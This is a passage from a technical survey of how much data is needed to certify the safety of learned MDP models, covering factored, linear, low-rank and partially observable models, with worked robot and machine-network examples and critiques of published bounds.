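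The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, covers both cases. The divergences of independent variables add up exactly, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the L1 distance by √(2 × KL). For a joint radius of 0.001, it is therefore enough to keep the total divergence within 0.0000005, or a tenth of that per machine. A Chernoff bound shows that 240 million observations per distribution are enough, which reduces the total to 19 billion transitions. This total is smaller by a factor of n, so it now grows in proportion to n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

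| | 10 machines | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Transitions for the full table | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transitions for the factored model, adding radii | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Transitions for the factored model, adding divergences | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

Some published rates look better still because they average over the variables. Abbeel, Koller and Ng (2006), in *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity*, report a result by Dasgupta in which the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, n. But that result divides the divergence by n. A safety proof needs a limit on the total divergence, which brings back the factor of n.

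The number of parents matters more than the number of variables, because each additional binary parent doubles the number of patterns. With nine parents per machine instead of three, adding radii would take slightly more data than the full table. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, prove that worst-case regret, the reward lost while learning, must grow exponentially with the number of parents, even if the learner knows every variable's parents.

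### Finding the worst case in a product of sets

The analyst now has an interval for each machine's failure probability and wants the worst distribution over whole next states. The allowed joint distributions are products, with one factor per machine, and they don't form a convex set. In an example by Schnitzer and colleagues, one variable has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. If these are the failure probabilities of two machines, an equal mixture of the lowest pair (0.2 and 0.1) and the highest pair (0.6 and 0.3) gives failure probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, but both machines fail together with probability 0.10. Independent machines with those probabilities would fail together with probability 0.08, so the mixture is not in the set.

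Ordinary linear programming doesn't apply directly to a set of this kind, but one exact method is to check its corners. If every machine but one has a fixed distribution, the average value of the next state is linear in the remaining machine's failure probability, so the worst case lies at an end of that machine's interval. The same holds for each machine in turn, so the analyst only has to try the combinations of interval ends, of which ten machines have 1,024. Variables with many values are much harder because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of values. Schnitzer and colleagues construct an interval set around a uniform distribution that has at least 184,756 corners for 20 outcomes, so two such variables would have at least 34 billion combinations.

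Interval arithmetic avoids this by multiplying the bounds. The two machines fail together with probability 0.02 to 0.18, only the first fails with probability 0.14 to 0.54, only the second with 0.04 to 0.24, and neither with 0.28 to 0.72. Each bound is correct on its own, but together they allow impossible combinations. For the lowest probability that both machines end up in the same state, interval arithmetic gives 0.30, which is valid but needlessly pessimistic, since checking the corners gives 0.42.

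The McCormick relaxation keeps more of the connection between the joint probability h and the separate probabilities p and q. Since p is at least 0.2 and q at least 0.1, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) is never negative, so h ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. Three similar inequalities come from the other pairs of bounds. All four are linear, so an ordinary solver can handle them, and in this example they give the exact answer, 0.42.

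Computation can grow much faster than the amount of data needed. If divergences add, 20 machines need only about twice as much data as ten. But by the formula of Schnitzer and colleagues, the linear program for one state-action pair grows from about 37,000 constraints with ten machines to 80 million with 20. The analyst would have to solve it for each of 10 million pairs, and again at every step, so verification may be infeasible.

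### Experiments with factored uncertainty sets

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the three methods on seven models with 100 to 262,144 states, allowing every probability to vary by 0.025. Interval arithmetic gave values 8% to 36% worse than the exact ones, while the McCormick values matched them to the precision reported. In the Aircraft model, two planes fly towards each other and one of them tries to cross the grid without a collision. Checking corners took 2,536 seconds on this model, the McCormick relaxation took 44 and interval arithmetic took 6. The exact guaranteed probability of a safe crossing was 0.73, and interval arithmetic gave 0.65.

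The researchers then learned models from simulated runs at 99.99% confidence. They gave a flat learner, which ignores the factored structure, a million runs in each of five domains and counted how many runs the factored methods needed to reach the same guarantee.

| Domain | Guarantee of the flat learner after 1,000,000 runs | Runs with L1 balls, adding radii | Runs with interval arithmetic | Runs with McCormick |
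|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability of safe crossing | 0.50 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen Lake, expected steps | 72.84 | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Stock trading, total reward | 3.90 | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Machine network, total reward | 35.34 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Drone delivery, probability of safe arrival | 0.07 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

The McCormick relaxation reduced the runs by a factor of 14 to 77 in the first four domains. The factor of almost 800 for the drones is less impressive than it looks, because a guaranteed 7% chance of safe arrival is useless and the flat learner had barely begun to learn. The paper states that interval methods consistently outperform L1 balls, but interval arithmetic needed twice as many runs for the drones.

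In the machine network, adding radii reduced the number of runs by only a quarter, while the McCormick relaxation reduced it by almost 99%. Much of the benefit of independence therefore depends on how the analyst combines the estimates. Stopping the runs as soon as the guarantee is good enough would require confidence sequences, which the paper doesn't use.

### Sharing parameters between states

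Parts of a system may also behave alike. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Relocatable Action Models* (Leffler, Littman and Edmunds, 2007), all states of the same type have the same possible outcomes, described relative to the current state, such as "slip and stay put".

This suits the robot better than independence does. Suppose its 1,000 states fall into ten types, such as smooth floor with a tote, and each action has at most five outcomes. There are then 100 distributions to learn instead of 10,000. Learning them to a radius of 0.001 takes about 2.5 billion samples, compared with 340 billion for the full table with five successors. The robot could also collect the samples in convenient places, because a slip in one aisle counts for every aisle of the same type.

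In the ring of machines, the reductions in required data from sharing and independence multiply. If all ten machines are identical and the effect of a restart depends only on its position relative to the machine, each transition provides ten observations of the same 80 distributions. The number of transitions required falls from 19 billion to about 1.5 billion.

A wrong type assignment is dangerous in the same way as a wrong independence claim. If one aisle has an oil stain that the analyst doesn't know about, its slips are averaged with those from the other aisles, and more data narrows the interval around a value that is wrong for that aisle.

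### Learning which variables matter

Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, developed a method that finds the parents of each state variable during learning when they aren't known in advance. Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs without Knowledge of the Transition Function's In-Degree*, describe it as the first such method with a formal guarantee on the number of samples.

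The basic test compares a small set of proposed parents with a larger one. If the small set is complete, adding variables changes the estimates only by noise. Suppose an analyst believes that a machine depends only on itself and its left neighbour, and estimates a failure probability of 0.06 when both are running. Splitting the same data by the state of the right neighbour gives 0.05 when that neighbour is running and 0.20 when it is down. If this difference is too large to be sampling error, the proposed set is missing a parent.

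To compare two possible sets of three parents, the learner needs data on up to six variables at once. In Chakraborty and Stone's bound, this replaces a factor of 2³ = 8 with the number of sets of six variables times 2⁶. That product is 13,440 for ten binary variables and 2.5 million for 20. The smaller factor applies if the analyst can rank the variables by likely relevance, for example by distance along the ring, even without knowing how many of the top-ranked variables are parents.

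For ten binary variables with three parents each, Rosenberg and Mansour's regret bound for unknown parents is 120 × √8 times the bound for known parents. Both bounds grow with the square root of time, so guaranteeing the same average regret would take about 115,000 times as much data. It is not known whether the factor of 120, which is the number of possible parent sets, is necessary.

Experiments suggest that much less data is needed. In a ring of four machines, Rosenberg and Mansour's learner did about as well without knowing the parents as an earlier algorithm that knew them, although four machines leave few parent sets to rule out. With eight machines and a known ordering, Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm found the right parents in about 400 steps. They required only 30 observations per pattern, a number they chose by trial because the theoretical one is extremely conservative. The result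 is encouraging for control, but a certificate can't use a threshold chosen by trial.

Certification also has to allow for parent sets that the data haven't yet ruled out. Rosenberg and Mansour's learner keeps every set that has passed the test so far and plans for the most favourable one. A verifier could instead take the worst value over all surviving sets. With high probability these include the true parent set, provided the analyst has set a correct upper limit on the number of parents.

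### When the independence claim is wrong

Real systems are rarely exactly factored. Lu and colleagues study a battery at a wind farm, where the electricity price depends mainly on the previous price but slightly on the wind. They ignore the wind's effect on price and divide the resulting error into two parts, neither of which more data can remove. One part comes from ignoring correlation between the variables' next values, and the other from leaving out some of a variable's parents, the current variables that affect its next value.

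In experiments on a synthetic model with four variables of five values each, treating all four as independent gave the smallest error when data were scarce. Dividing them into two groups worked best at intermediate sample sizes, and the unfactored model was best when data were plentiful. In the wind farm problem, with 60,000 data points, the factored model reduced penalty costs by 19.3% compared with the unfactored one.

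A guarantee requires a limit on the remaining bias. Lu and colleagues give one based on the largest error in the probability of any single next state, but their formula can't be right as printed. Suppose the number of running machines in the ring is always even at the next step, and all 512 such states are equally likely. Each machine then runs half the time, so the factored model gives all 1,024 states the same probability. No single probability is off by more than 0.001, but the true chance of an even number is 1, and the model gives 0.5. With a reward of 1 for every even state and a discount factor of 0.5, the printed formula limits the bias to 0.002, while the actual bias is 0.5. Replacing the single-state error with half the L1 distance, as in the simulation lemma, makes the formula valid.

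An uncertainty set built on a false independence claim can exclude the true system however much data the analyst collects. Suppose two machines fail only when their shared power supply cuts out, which happens with probability 0.01 per step, and the administrator restores both at once. The data correctly show a failure probability of 0.01 for each machine, and the factored model multiplies these to get 0.0001 for a joint failure. Over 100 steps, it predicts a 1% chance of at least one joint failure, when the true chance is 63%. With few data, the intervals may be wide enough for the bound to cover the truth by accident. As data accumulate, the intervals narrow around the wrong joint failure probability, and the stated 99% confidence no longer holds.

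A missing parent causes a different error, which depends on the policy. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 when the cooling is on and 0.20 when it is off, and the cooling is off in 5% of the logs. A model without the cooling variable estimates a failure probability of about 0.02. If a new policy switches off the cooling to save electricity, the machine fails with probability 0.20, about ten times the certified rate.

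The analyst can look for both errors in the data. To find missing parents, the analyst can use the same test as structure learning. To find correlation, the analyst compares how often two machines fail together with the product of their separate failure rates. Estimating this to within 0.0005 for every pair of machines in the ring, under every combination of parent values and actions, takes about 20 billion transitions with even exploration, roughly as many as the smaller factored budget.

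Passing such a test only limits how far the variables can be from independent, and the analyst has to add that limit to the radius of the set. Tests on pairs can also miss dependence among larger groups. In the example with an even number of running machines, any nine of the ten are mutually independent, so only a test on all ten can detect the dependence. A test for every possible dependence has to cover all states and all joint outcomes, so the data it needs again grows with the number of states.

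The claim therefore has to rest partly on knowledge of the system, such as wiring diagrams that show separate power supplies or physical laws that limit what can affect what. If two neighbouring machines might share a supply, the analyst can merge them into one variable with four values. The merged variable has four parents instead of three, and the budget based on adding radii roughly doubles, from 190 billion to 360 billion transitions.

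## Replacing states with features in linear and low-rank models

Factoring saves little when a single variable, such as the robot's position, makes up most of the state. The analyst can instead describe each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assume that the transition probabilities depend on them linearly. The data needed can then grow with d instead of the number of states. The saving depends on which parts of the linear formula are unknown.

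### What the analyst knows and what is left to learn

In a linear mixture, the analyst already has d complete models of the system, P₁ to P_d, and lacks only their weights:

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_dP_d(s′ | s, a)

The weights are the same at every state-action pair. One base model might describe a robot that pulls to the left and another a robot that pulls to the right.

A linear MDP has the form

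P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′)

In a linear MDP, the analyst knows the features φ but not the measures μ, which contain one number per feature for every next state. A low-rank MDP has the same form, but the features are also unknown.

| Model | Known | Unknown | Unknown numbers for the robot if d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | Base models | Weights | 20 |
| Linear MDP | Features | Measures over next states | 20,000 |
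| Low-rank MDP | Only d and a class of candidate functions | Features and measures | 220,000 |

### The confidence ellipsoid for a linear mixture

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020) learn the weights by predicting the value of the next state instead of the next state itself. Let V give each state a value between 0 and 1, such as the chance of eventual success. For a given state-action pair, let x be the list of average values of V over next states under each of the d base models. The true average is then θ·x. If the analyst fixes V before the trial, each trial gives a known x and a noisy measurement y = V(s′) of θ·x.

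Ridge regression estimates the weights from n trials:

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹(x₁y₁ + … + x_ny_n), where Λ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ

The small constant λ keeps the matrix Λ invertible. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, containing every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

The standard radius, from work by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári in 2011, is

β = ½√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det Λ / λᵈ)) + B√λ

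where B is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector. The first term covers the noise in the measurements, and the second covers the pull of ridge regression towards zero. At confidence 1 − δ, these ellipsoids form a confidence sequence, so the analyst can stop at any time.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated average value at a pair with averages x is off by at most β√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x). These errors add up over the H steps of a run, so the estimated success probability is off by at most H times the largest one-step error. The ellipsoid also limits the L1 error of the whole model. Since each base model is a probability distribution, the L1 distance at any pair is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the weights.

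### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the robot behaves like the left-pulling model with weight 0.7 and like the right-pulling model with weight 0.3. Technicians don't know these weights and run 10,000 trials at each of two locations. At the first location, the chance of success after the move averages 0.8 under the left-pulling model and 0.6 under the right-pulling one. At the second, the averages are 0.6 and 0.8, respectively.

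If the observed averages are 0.74 and 0.66, solving two equations gives weights of almost exactly 0.7 and 0.3. With λ = 1 and B = 1, the matrix Λ has 10,001 on the diagonal and 9,600 elsewhere. Its determinant is about 7.86 million, so at 99% confidence β = ½√(9.2 + 15.9) + 1 = 3.5.

The ellipse's half-width is 0.025 in the direction where both weights rise together and 0.175, seven times as large, in the direction where one rises and the other falls. It is longer in the second direction because the two test places are too similar to separate the weights well.

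This affects predictions elsewhere. In an open aisle where both models give 0.7, the prediction is 0.70 ± 0.025. Beside the walkway, where the left-pulling model gives 0.9 and the right-pulling one gives 0.1, the prediction is 0.66 ± 0.10. If the weights are known to add up to 1, the aisle prediction is exactly 0.7, but the margin beside the walkway hardly changes.

A 100-step run requires a walkway margin of 0.0005, and narrowing the margin that far takes about 1.3 billion trials in these two places. About 120 million trials are enough if the technicians can find one place where only the left-pulling model succeeds and another where only the right-pulling model does. Both totals are far below the 340 billion samples needed for a full table with five successors per pair, and the technicians don't have to visit the other 9,998 pairs.

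### Rates and computation for linear mixtures

*Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2023) proves that on the order of d²/ε² runs are enough to plan for any reward specified later, if the total reward is at most 1. The rate contains neither S nor A, and H appears only in logarithms. The method gives more weight to measurements with lower estimated variance.

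The proof of a matching lower bound uses a model with only three states. Each action is a list of d − 1 plus or minus signs, and each sign changes the chance of reaching the rewarding state by a tiny amount Δ. If Δ is around 1/√K, then K runs are too few to determine most of the signs. The learner gets a fixed share of them wrong and loses about d/√K in value, so a loss of at most ε requires K to be of order d²/ε². Knowing the reward in advance wouldn't help here, because it is the same in every model in the construction. With a full table, knowing the reward saves a factor of S. But the construction needs 2^(d−1) actions, so for a robot with ten actions it applies only up to d = 4.

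Ayoub and colleagues point out that a full table is itself a linear mixture, with one base model for each of its S²A transition probabilities. Setting d = S²A in the general mixture rate gives far more runs than the table rate of S²A/ε². For the robot, the mixture rate is therefore lower than the table rate only with fewer than about 3,200 base models, or about 220 if each state-action pair has five successors.

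The theorem's constants are too large for it to be useful in estimating how much data is needed. For two base models and 10,000 runs of 100 steps, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a radius of about 2,000 estimated standard deviations, compared with seven for the ellipsoid in the example.

A verifier can compute a lower bound on the value by the usual backward calculation, using θ̂·x − β√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) as the worst average at each pair. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) uses the optimistic version, taking a separate maximum over the weights at each pair. Choosing the worst case separately at each pair makes the set rectangular, so the bound is valid but may be pessimistic. Requiring the same weights everywhere would give a tighter bound, but Ayoub and colleagues note that the corresponding search for the best case is computationally intractable in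 general. Computation still grows with the number of states, since the backward calculation visits all of them.

Learning from values has another limitation, which Ayoub and colleagues demonstrate with a test model called WideTree. The first action determines whether the reward is 0 or 1, and the second only selects one of many final states with the same reward. Their algorithm quickly found the right first action but learned a poor model of the second step. This uses data efficiently for that reward, but the same data would not support a claim about which final state the system reaches.

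### Why a linear MDP can predict values without an accurate model

In a linear MDP, the average of a value function V over the next state is φ(s, a)·w, where each wᵢ is the sum of μᵢ(s′)V(s′) over all next states s′. For any one V, the only unknowns are the d entries of w, however many states there are. The analyst can estimate them by the same regression, with the features φ in place of x.

A sample size that doesn't depend on S bounds the errors of value predictions, but not the total variation error of the model. Suppose every action sends a tote to a shelf drawn from the same unknown distribution over 1,000 shelves. A single constant feature describes this system, so d = 1. If the shelves are equally likely, getting the average L1 error down to 0.001 still takes the 640 million samples calculated earlier, and with a million shelves it would take 640 billion. Estimating the probability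 of one group of shelves, chosen in advance, to within 0.0005 at 99% confidence takes about 11 million samples for either number of shelves.

Reward-free results for linear MDPs are consistent with this. They cover rewards chosen after the data is collected, but only rewards that are linear in the features. In the shelf example, every permitted reward is constant, so none distinguishes one shelf from another. In larger models, the restriction keeps the set of possible value functions small enough to control all their errors at once.

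A verifier can use such a set to bound a policy's value for a property fixed in advance, adding a feature that marks the target if necessary. The bound also covers state-action pairs that are missing from the data, if their features are linear combinations of features that do appear. Each step of the calculation needs fresh data or a larger radius, because its value function depends on earlier estimates.

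The verifier cannot validly treat the fitted probabilities as an L1 ball, put them into the 100-step rule, or use them to check a requirement that someone chose after studying the data. The fitted probabilities might not form a distribution, because the regression can produce negative values.

Replacing the robot's 1,000 states with a few dozen features may save little data over a long horizon. The reward-free rates that Zhang and colleagues list for linear MDPs include d³H⁴/ε² and d²H⁵/ε² runs, when transition probabilities vary by step and the reward at each step is at most 1. With 20 features and a tolerance of 5% of the maximum total reward, the smaller rate gives 32 billion runs, compared with 400 billion for a full table. Above about 46 features, the full table has the lower proven rate. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

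### Fitting an unknown low-rank model

Even when a model has low rank, the data needed can grow with the number of states. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove this in *FLAMBE* with a model of M starting states, in each of which one of two actions leads to a reward. The model has rank 2, but knowing the right action in one state gives no information about the right action in any other. After M/2 runs, there is still at least a one-in-eight chance that the learner's policy falls short of the best one by 1/8 or more. If the states are camera images, M is larger than the number of runs anyone could carry out.

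The missing information comes from realizability, the assumption that the true features and measures are in a given class of candidates. The FLAMBE algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Follow the current exploration policies, take a random action at the end and record the next state.
2. Choose the candidate features and measures that give the recorded transitions the highest likelihood.
3. Use the fitted model to find policies that reach combinations of features with little data.

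For a fixed sampling policy and independent samples, the error bound depends on the size of the class through its logarithm. Let h² be a candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the true model, averaged over the sampled pairs. After n samples, the probability that this candidate has a higher likelihood than the true model is at most (1 − h²)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nh²). Summing this bound over N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the highest likelihood has h² ≤ ln(N/δ)/n. Its average total variation error is then at most √(2 ln(N/δ)/n).

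With a million candidates, an average error of 0.0005 takes about 150 million samples. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^16,000,000 models, which raises the bound to 89 trillion samples, more than the 14 trillion for the robot's full table. Counting parameters probably overstates how varied these models are, but a tighter bound would need a proof. In the shelf example, the logarithm of the size of a class containing every distribution over S shelves grows with S, so the number of samples needed again depends on the number of states.

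These errors are averages because the likelihood contains only the recorded transitions. With an average error of 0.0005, the model can still be completely wrong at pairs that make up 0.05% of the data. Agarwal and colleagues extend the guarantee from the data to the states that any policy visits. In a low-rank model, the probability of reaching a state is linear in the previous pair's features, so data that cover these features also cover the states that other policies can reach.

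By the 100-step rule, an average error of 0.0005 at each step is enough for the warehouse owner. But this average gives no margin for an individual pair, and no guarantee if someone starts the robot in an aisle it rarely reaches from its dock.

FLAMBE's proven rate is H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ runs, times the logarithm of the class size. For the robot with five features, that is about 10⁹¹ runs before constants and logarithms. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the rate to H³d²A(d² + A)/ε². Its algorithm collects one run per policy instead of a large batch and targets runs on which its estimated error is largest. The robot would need 35 quadrillion runs for an average error of 0.0005, or 3.5 trillion to find a policy within 0.05 of the best. The comparable rate for a full table gives 400 billion, so by these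 bounds a five-feature model needs fewer runs than a full table only above about 3,000 states.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order HdA/ε² runs. With known features, the learner can infer the effects of all the actions from a few whose features are independent, but with unknown features it has to try every action. They conclude that low-rank models are strictly harder to learn than linear MDPs. But their comparison uses a known upper bound of d³H⁴/ε² for linear MDPs, so it separates the two only if A exceeds about d²H³, which it doesn't with ten actions and 100 steps.

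All these results assume the computer finds the candidate with the highest likelihood. Training a neural network may not find it, and the proof doesn't cover a network that stops at a worse solution.

### Exploring without breaking a safety limit

Taking random actions near people may be unacceptable. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, assume that the operator has a safe policy and knows how far its expected cost lies below the limit. The algorithm stays close to this policy at first. It then adds other policies only if their estimated cost, plus the possible model error and an allowance for random actions, stays within the limit. With high probability, every policy it uses during exploration stays within the limit. The limit applies to expected cost, so individual runs can still end in an accident.

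The claim in the title treats the safety margins as constants. Suppose the robot may enter the walkway in at most 2% of runs, and the known policy does so in 1%. In the low-rank bound, margins this small multiply the number of runs by more than ten billion compared with unrestricted exploration. This is an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that safe exploration needs almost no extra runs under a strict limit.

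### When the features are slightly wrong

Suppose a linear formula predicts the average next-state value at every pair to within ζ. In the two-place example, the prediction beside the walkway equals 2.36 times the value measured in the first place minus 1.64 times the value measured in the second. If the formula is off by ζ in opposite directions in the two places, the prediction shifts by 4ζ. The formula's own error beside the walkway can add another ζ. With ζ = 0.01, the total error can reach 0.05 in a single step, and more trials don't reduce it.

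Choosing the test pairs well limits this amplification to √d, by a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, so the error over a run is at most Hζ(1 + √d). With 20 features and 100 steps, ζ must stay below about 0.00009 to keep this bound within 0.05, even with unlimited data.

An ellipsoid whose radius β doesn't account for ζ eventually shrinks around the wrong weights. Adding ζ√n to β prevents this, but the set then stops shrinking once ζ dominates the sampling error. Ayoub and colleagues mention that a larger radius would extend their results to this case, but leave the details to future work.

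Reducing the error to near ζ can require an exponential amount of data. In d dimensions, there can be about exp(dζ²/4) feature vectors of length 1 whose inner products with one another are all within ζ of 0. Suppose each vector belongs to one action, and only one action succeeds. A linear formula with that action's vector as its weights predicts 1 for it and values within ζ of 0 for all the others, so the features are accurate to within ζ. But each failed attempt rules out only one action, and with 1,000 features and ζ = 0.25, there are about six million actions to search.

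In 2020, Du and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound for long horizons, using a tree with 2ᴴ action sequences. Lattimore and Szepesvári replied that features remain useful if the learner accepts an error of order ζ√d, which it can reach with polynomially many samples from a simulator. Van Roy and Dong also reconciled the lower bound with earlier proofs that such problems are tractable. The exponential sample requirement therefore applies when ζ is large compared with 1/√d. For the robot's 100 steps and ζ = 0.05, the tree needs about 110,000 features, more than the robot has state-action pairs. For a model with 20 features, the accumulated bias is a greater risk.

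Features from an arbitrary deep network have no guaranteed limit on ζ, and Steier warns that applying linear bounds to them can create false confidence. He suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the prediction errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. This can expose bad features, but it measures average errors on the states a random policy visits. Checking one value function to within 0.0001 at each of the robot's 10,000 pairs would take about 7 trillion trials, half the number needed for the full table with 1,000 possible successors. So a limit on ζ tight enough for a certificate has to come mainly from knowledge of how the system works.

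## Learning when the state is only partly observed

The methods so far assume that the analyst can see the system's state, so that every trial adds to a count for a particular state-action pair. Many systems show only part of their state. The warehouse robot, for example, might have no battery gauge, only a warning light that is sometimes wrong. When states are hidden, the data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, and some facts about those states can't be learned from any amount of data.

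### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden. After each action, the system moves to a new state, and the analyst sees only an observation whose distribution depends on that state. The transition and observation probabilities may both be unknown.

The belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given all actions and observations so far. To update it, the analyst applies the transition probabilities, multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the latest observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the battery is low with probability 0.10 after a move, and the light comes on in 80% of steps with a low battery and 20% of steps with a charged one. If the light is on, the probability of a low battery rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. If the battery's condition doesn't change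 and the light is on again at the next step, the probability rises to 0.64.

The best action depends on the history only through the belief state, but an analyst who is still learning the model can't calculate the belief state. The analyst could treat the whole history as the state instead, but with ten actions and two possible light readings, there are about 10^130 possible histories after 100 steps. However, *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Paludo Licks and De Giacomo, 2022) shows that if only finitely many belief states can ever occur, they serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, which a learner can discover from the histories.

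Hidden states don't affect the test of one fixed policy, provided that we can observe whether each run succeeds. About 1,060 runs are still enough to meet the owner's tolerance.

### The combination lock

Learning a good policy can take exponentially many runs even with few hidden states. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove this with a model that works like a combination lock. Each of the H steps has a good state and a bad state, for a total of 2H. One secret sequence of actions keeps the system in the good states, and any wrong action moves it to the bad ones for the rest of the run. Good and bad states produce the same observations. At the end, the good state gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, and the bad state does so with probability ½.

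A failed attempt does not show how many actions were right, so finding the code is like finding the best of A^H slot machines, which takes on the order of A^H/ε² runs.

With two actions, a 20-step lock has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible codes, and a 100-step lock has 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. At one move per second, trying every code would take 243 days for the 20-step lock and about 4 × 10^24 years for the 100-step lock. If the learner could see the states, it would need at most 100 runs to find the 100-step code, because the first wrong move in each run would show that the other action was correct.

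The same construction limits safety proofs. Suppose the secret sequence of operator commands causes an accident, and the owner wants proof that no such sequence exists. Until someone has tried every sequence, the uncertainty set contains a model in which an untried one causes the accident, so the worst-case probability of an accident stays at 1. To avoid trying them all, the owner needs informative sensors or some other knowledge of the system.

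### Enough data but too much computation

A learner can also be unable to find the model even with enough data. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) relates this difficulty to a problem called learning parity with noise. Suppose each row of data contains 100 random bits and a label. The label records whether a fixed, secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, but it is wrong 10% of the time. The learner has to predict the label.

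A hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions, can generate these rows with only four hidden states, because it only has to track the current bit and whether the count so far is odd or even. About 330 rows are enough to identify the subset with 99% confidence, because there are 2^100 subsets and the chance that a given wrong one fits n rows at least as well as the right one is at most 0.8^n. The search for the subset is the difficult part. A computer could find it by solving linear equations if the rows had no noise, but researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists for noisy rows.

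Mossel and Roch also give an algorithm that needs only polynomial time and data if the model's matrices are not too close to singular and no hidden state is too rare. A singular transition matrix maps some different mixtures of current states to the same distribution over next states, which erases information about the past. All the matrices in the parity model are singular, so the result doesn't cover it. The result also doesn't cover models where the number of hidden states differs from the number of possible observations, which are common in practice.

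Computation remains a problem even when the model is known exactly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

### Observations that separate hidden states

The number of runs becomes polynomial if observations carry enough information about the hidden state. Jin, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and Liu used such a condition in 2020, and *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) extended it to observations over several steps. The 2022 paper calls a POMDP weakly revealing if different mixtures of hidden states produce observation distributions that differ by a margin α. In the L1 form of the condition, two mixtures at distance D must produce observation distributions at least αD apart.

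α can be 0 even when the observations distinguish every pair of individual states. For example, if a light is always on when a battery is low, never on when it is full and on half the time when it is half full, the long-run share of time the light is on distinguishes any two levels. But an equal mixture of low and full batteries gives the same share as a half-full battery, so α is 0.

For the warning light that comes on in 80% of low-battery steps and 20% of the others, α is 0.6. For a worse light, with rates of 51% and 49%, α is 0.02. Suppose the owner knows these rates and wants to learn, to within 0.05, how often the battery is low at a given step. The share of runs with the light on must then be accurate to within 0.03 for the first light and 0.001 for the second. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 2,900 runs with the first light and 2.6 million with the second. The second light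 needs 900 times as much data because its α is 30 times smaller and the number of runs grows as 1/α².

In general, this 1/α² growth is unavoidable when learning a near-optimal policy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, prove the lower bounds in the table below, which assume a total reward of at most 1 and allow transition probabilities to vary by step. O is the number of possible observations, and the table omits constants and logarithms.

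| Steps needed to separate the hidden states | No method can guarantee success with fewer runs than | Runs proven to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S√O · AH/(α²ε²) | S²OA(1 + SA/O)H³/(α²ε²) |
| m, at least 2 | max(S^1.5, SA) · √O · A^(m−1)H/(α²ε²) | S²OA^m(1 + SA/O)H³/(α²ε²) |

With visible states, the corresponding lower bound is SAH/ε² runs. In the one-step case, hiding the states multiplies this bound by √O/α², which is about eight million for 1,000 hidden states, 1,000 observations, 100 steps and an α of 0.002. The one-step theorem requires ε to be at most 0.01 and α to be at most 1/(5H), so it doesn't directly cover the owner's tolerance of 0.05 or a light with an α of 0.02.

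The proof for the multi-step case adds a test to the combination lock. At any point, the learner can give up the run and take a special action that produces one informative observation. From the bad state, this observation is equally likely to be any of O outcomes, while from the good state some outcomes are slightly more likely. Telling a uniform distribution from one at distance σ takes on the order of √O/σ² samples. But even the correct first move leads to the good state with probability only ε, which shrinks the difference to σε. The test therefore takes on the order of √O/(σ²ε²) samples, so the effects of a weak sensor (small σ) and a small tolerance (small ε) multiply.

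When it takes several steps to tell the states apart, the learner may also have to find the actions that distinguish them, which accounts for the factor A^(m−1). With ten actions and m = 5, this factor is 10,000. These actions may also be useless for the task. For example, a robot may have to abandon its delivery to test its brakes.

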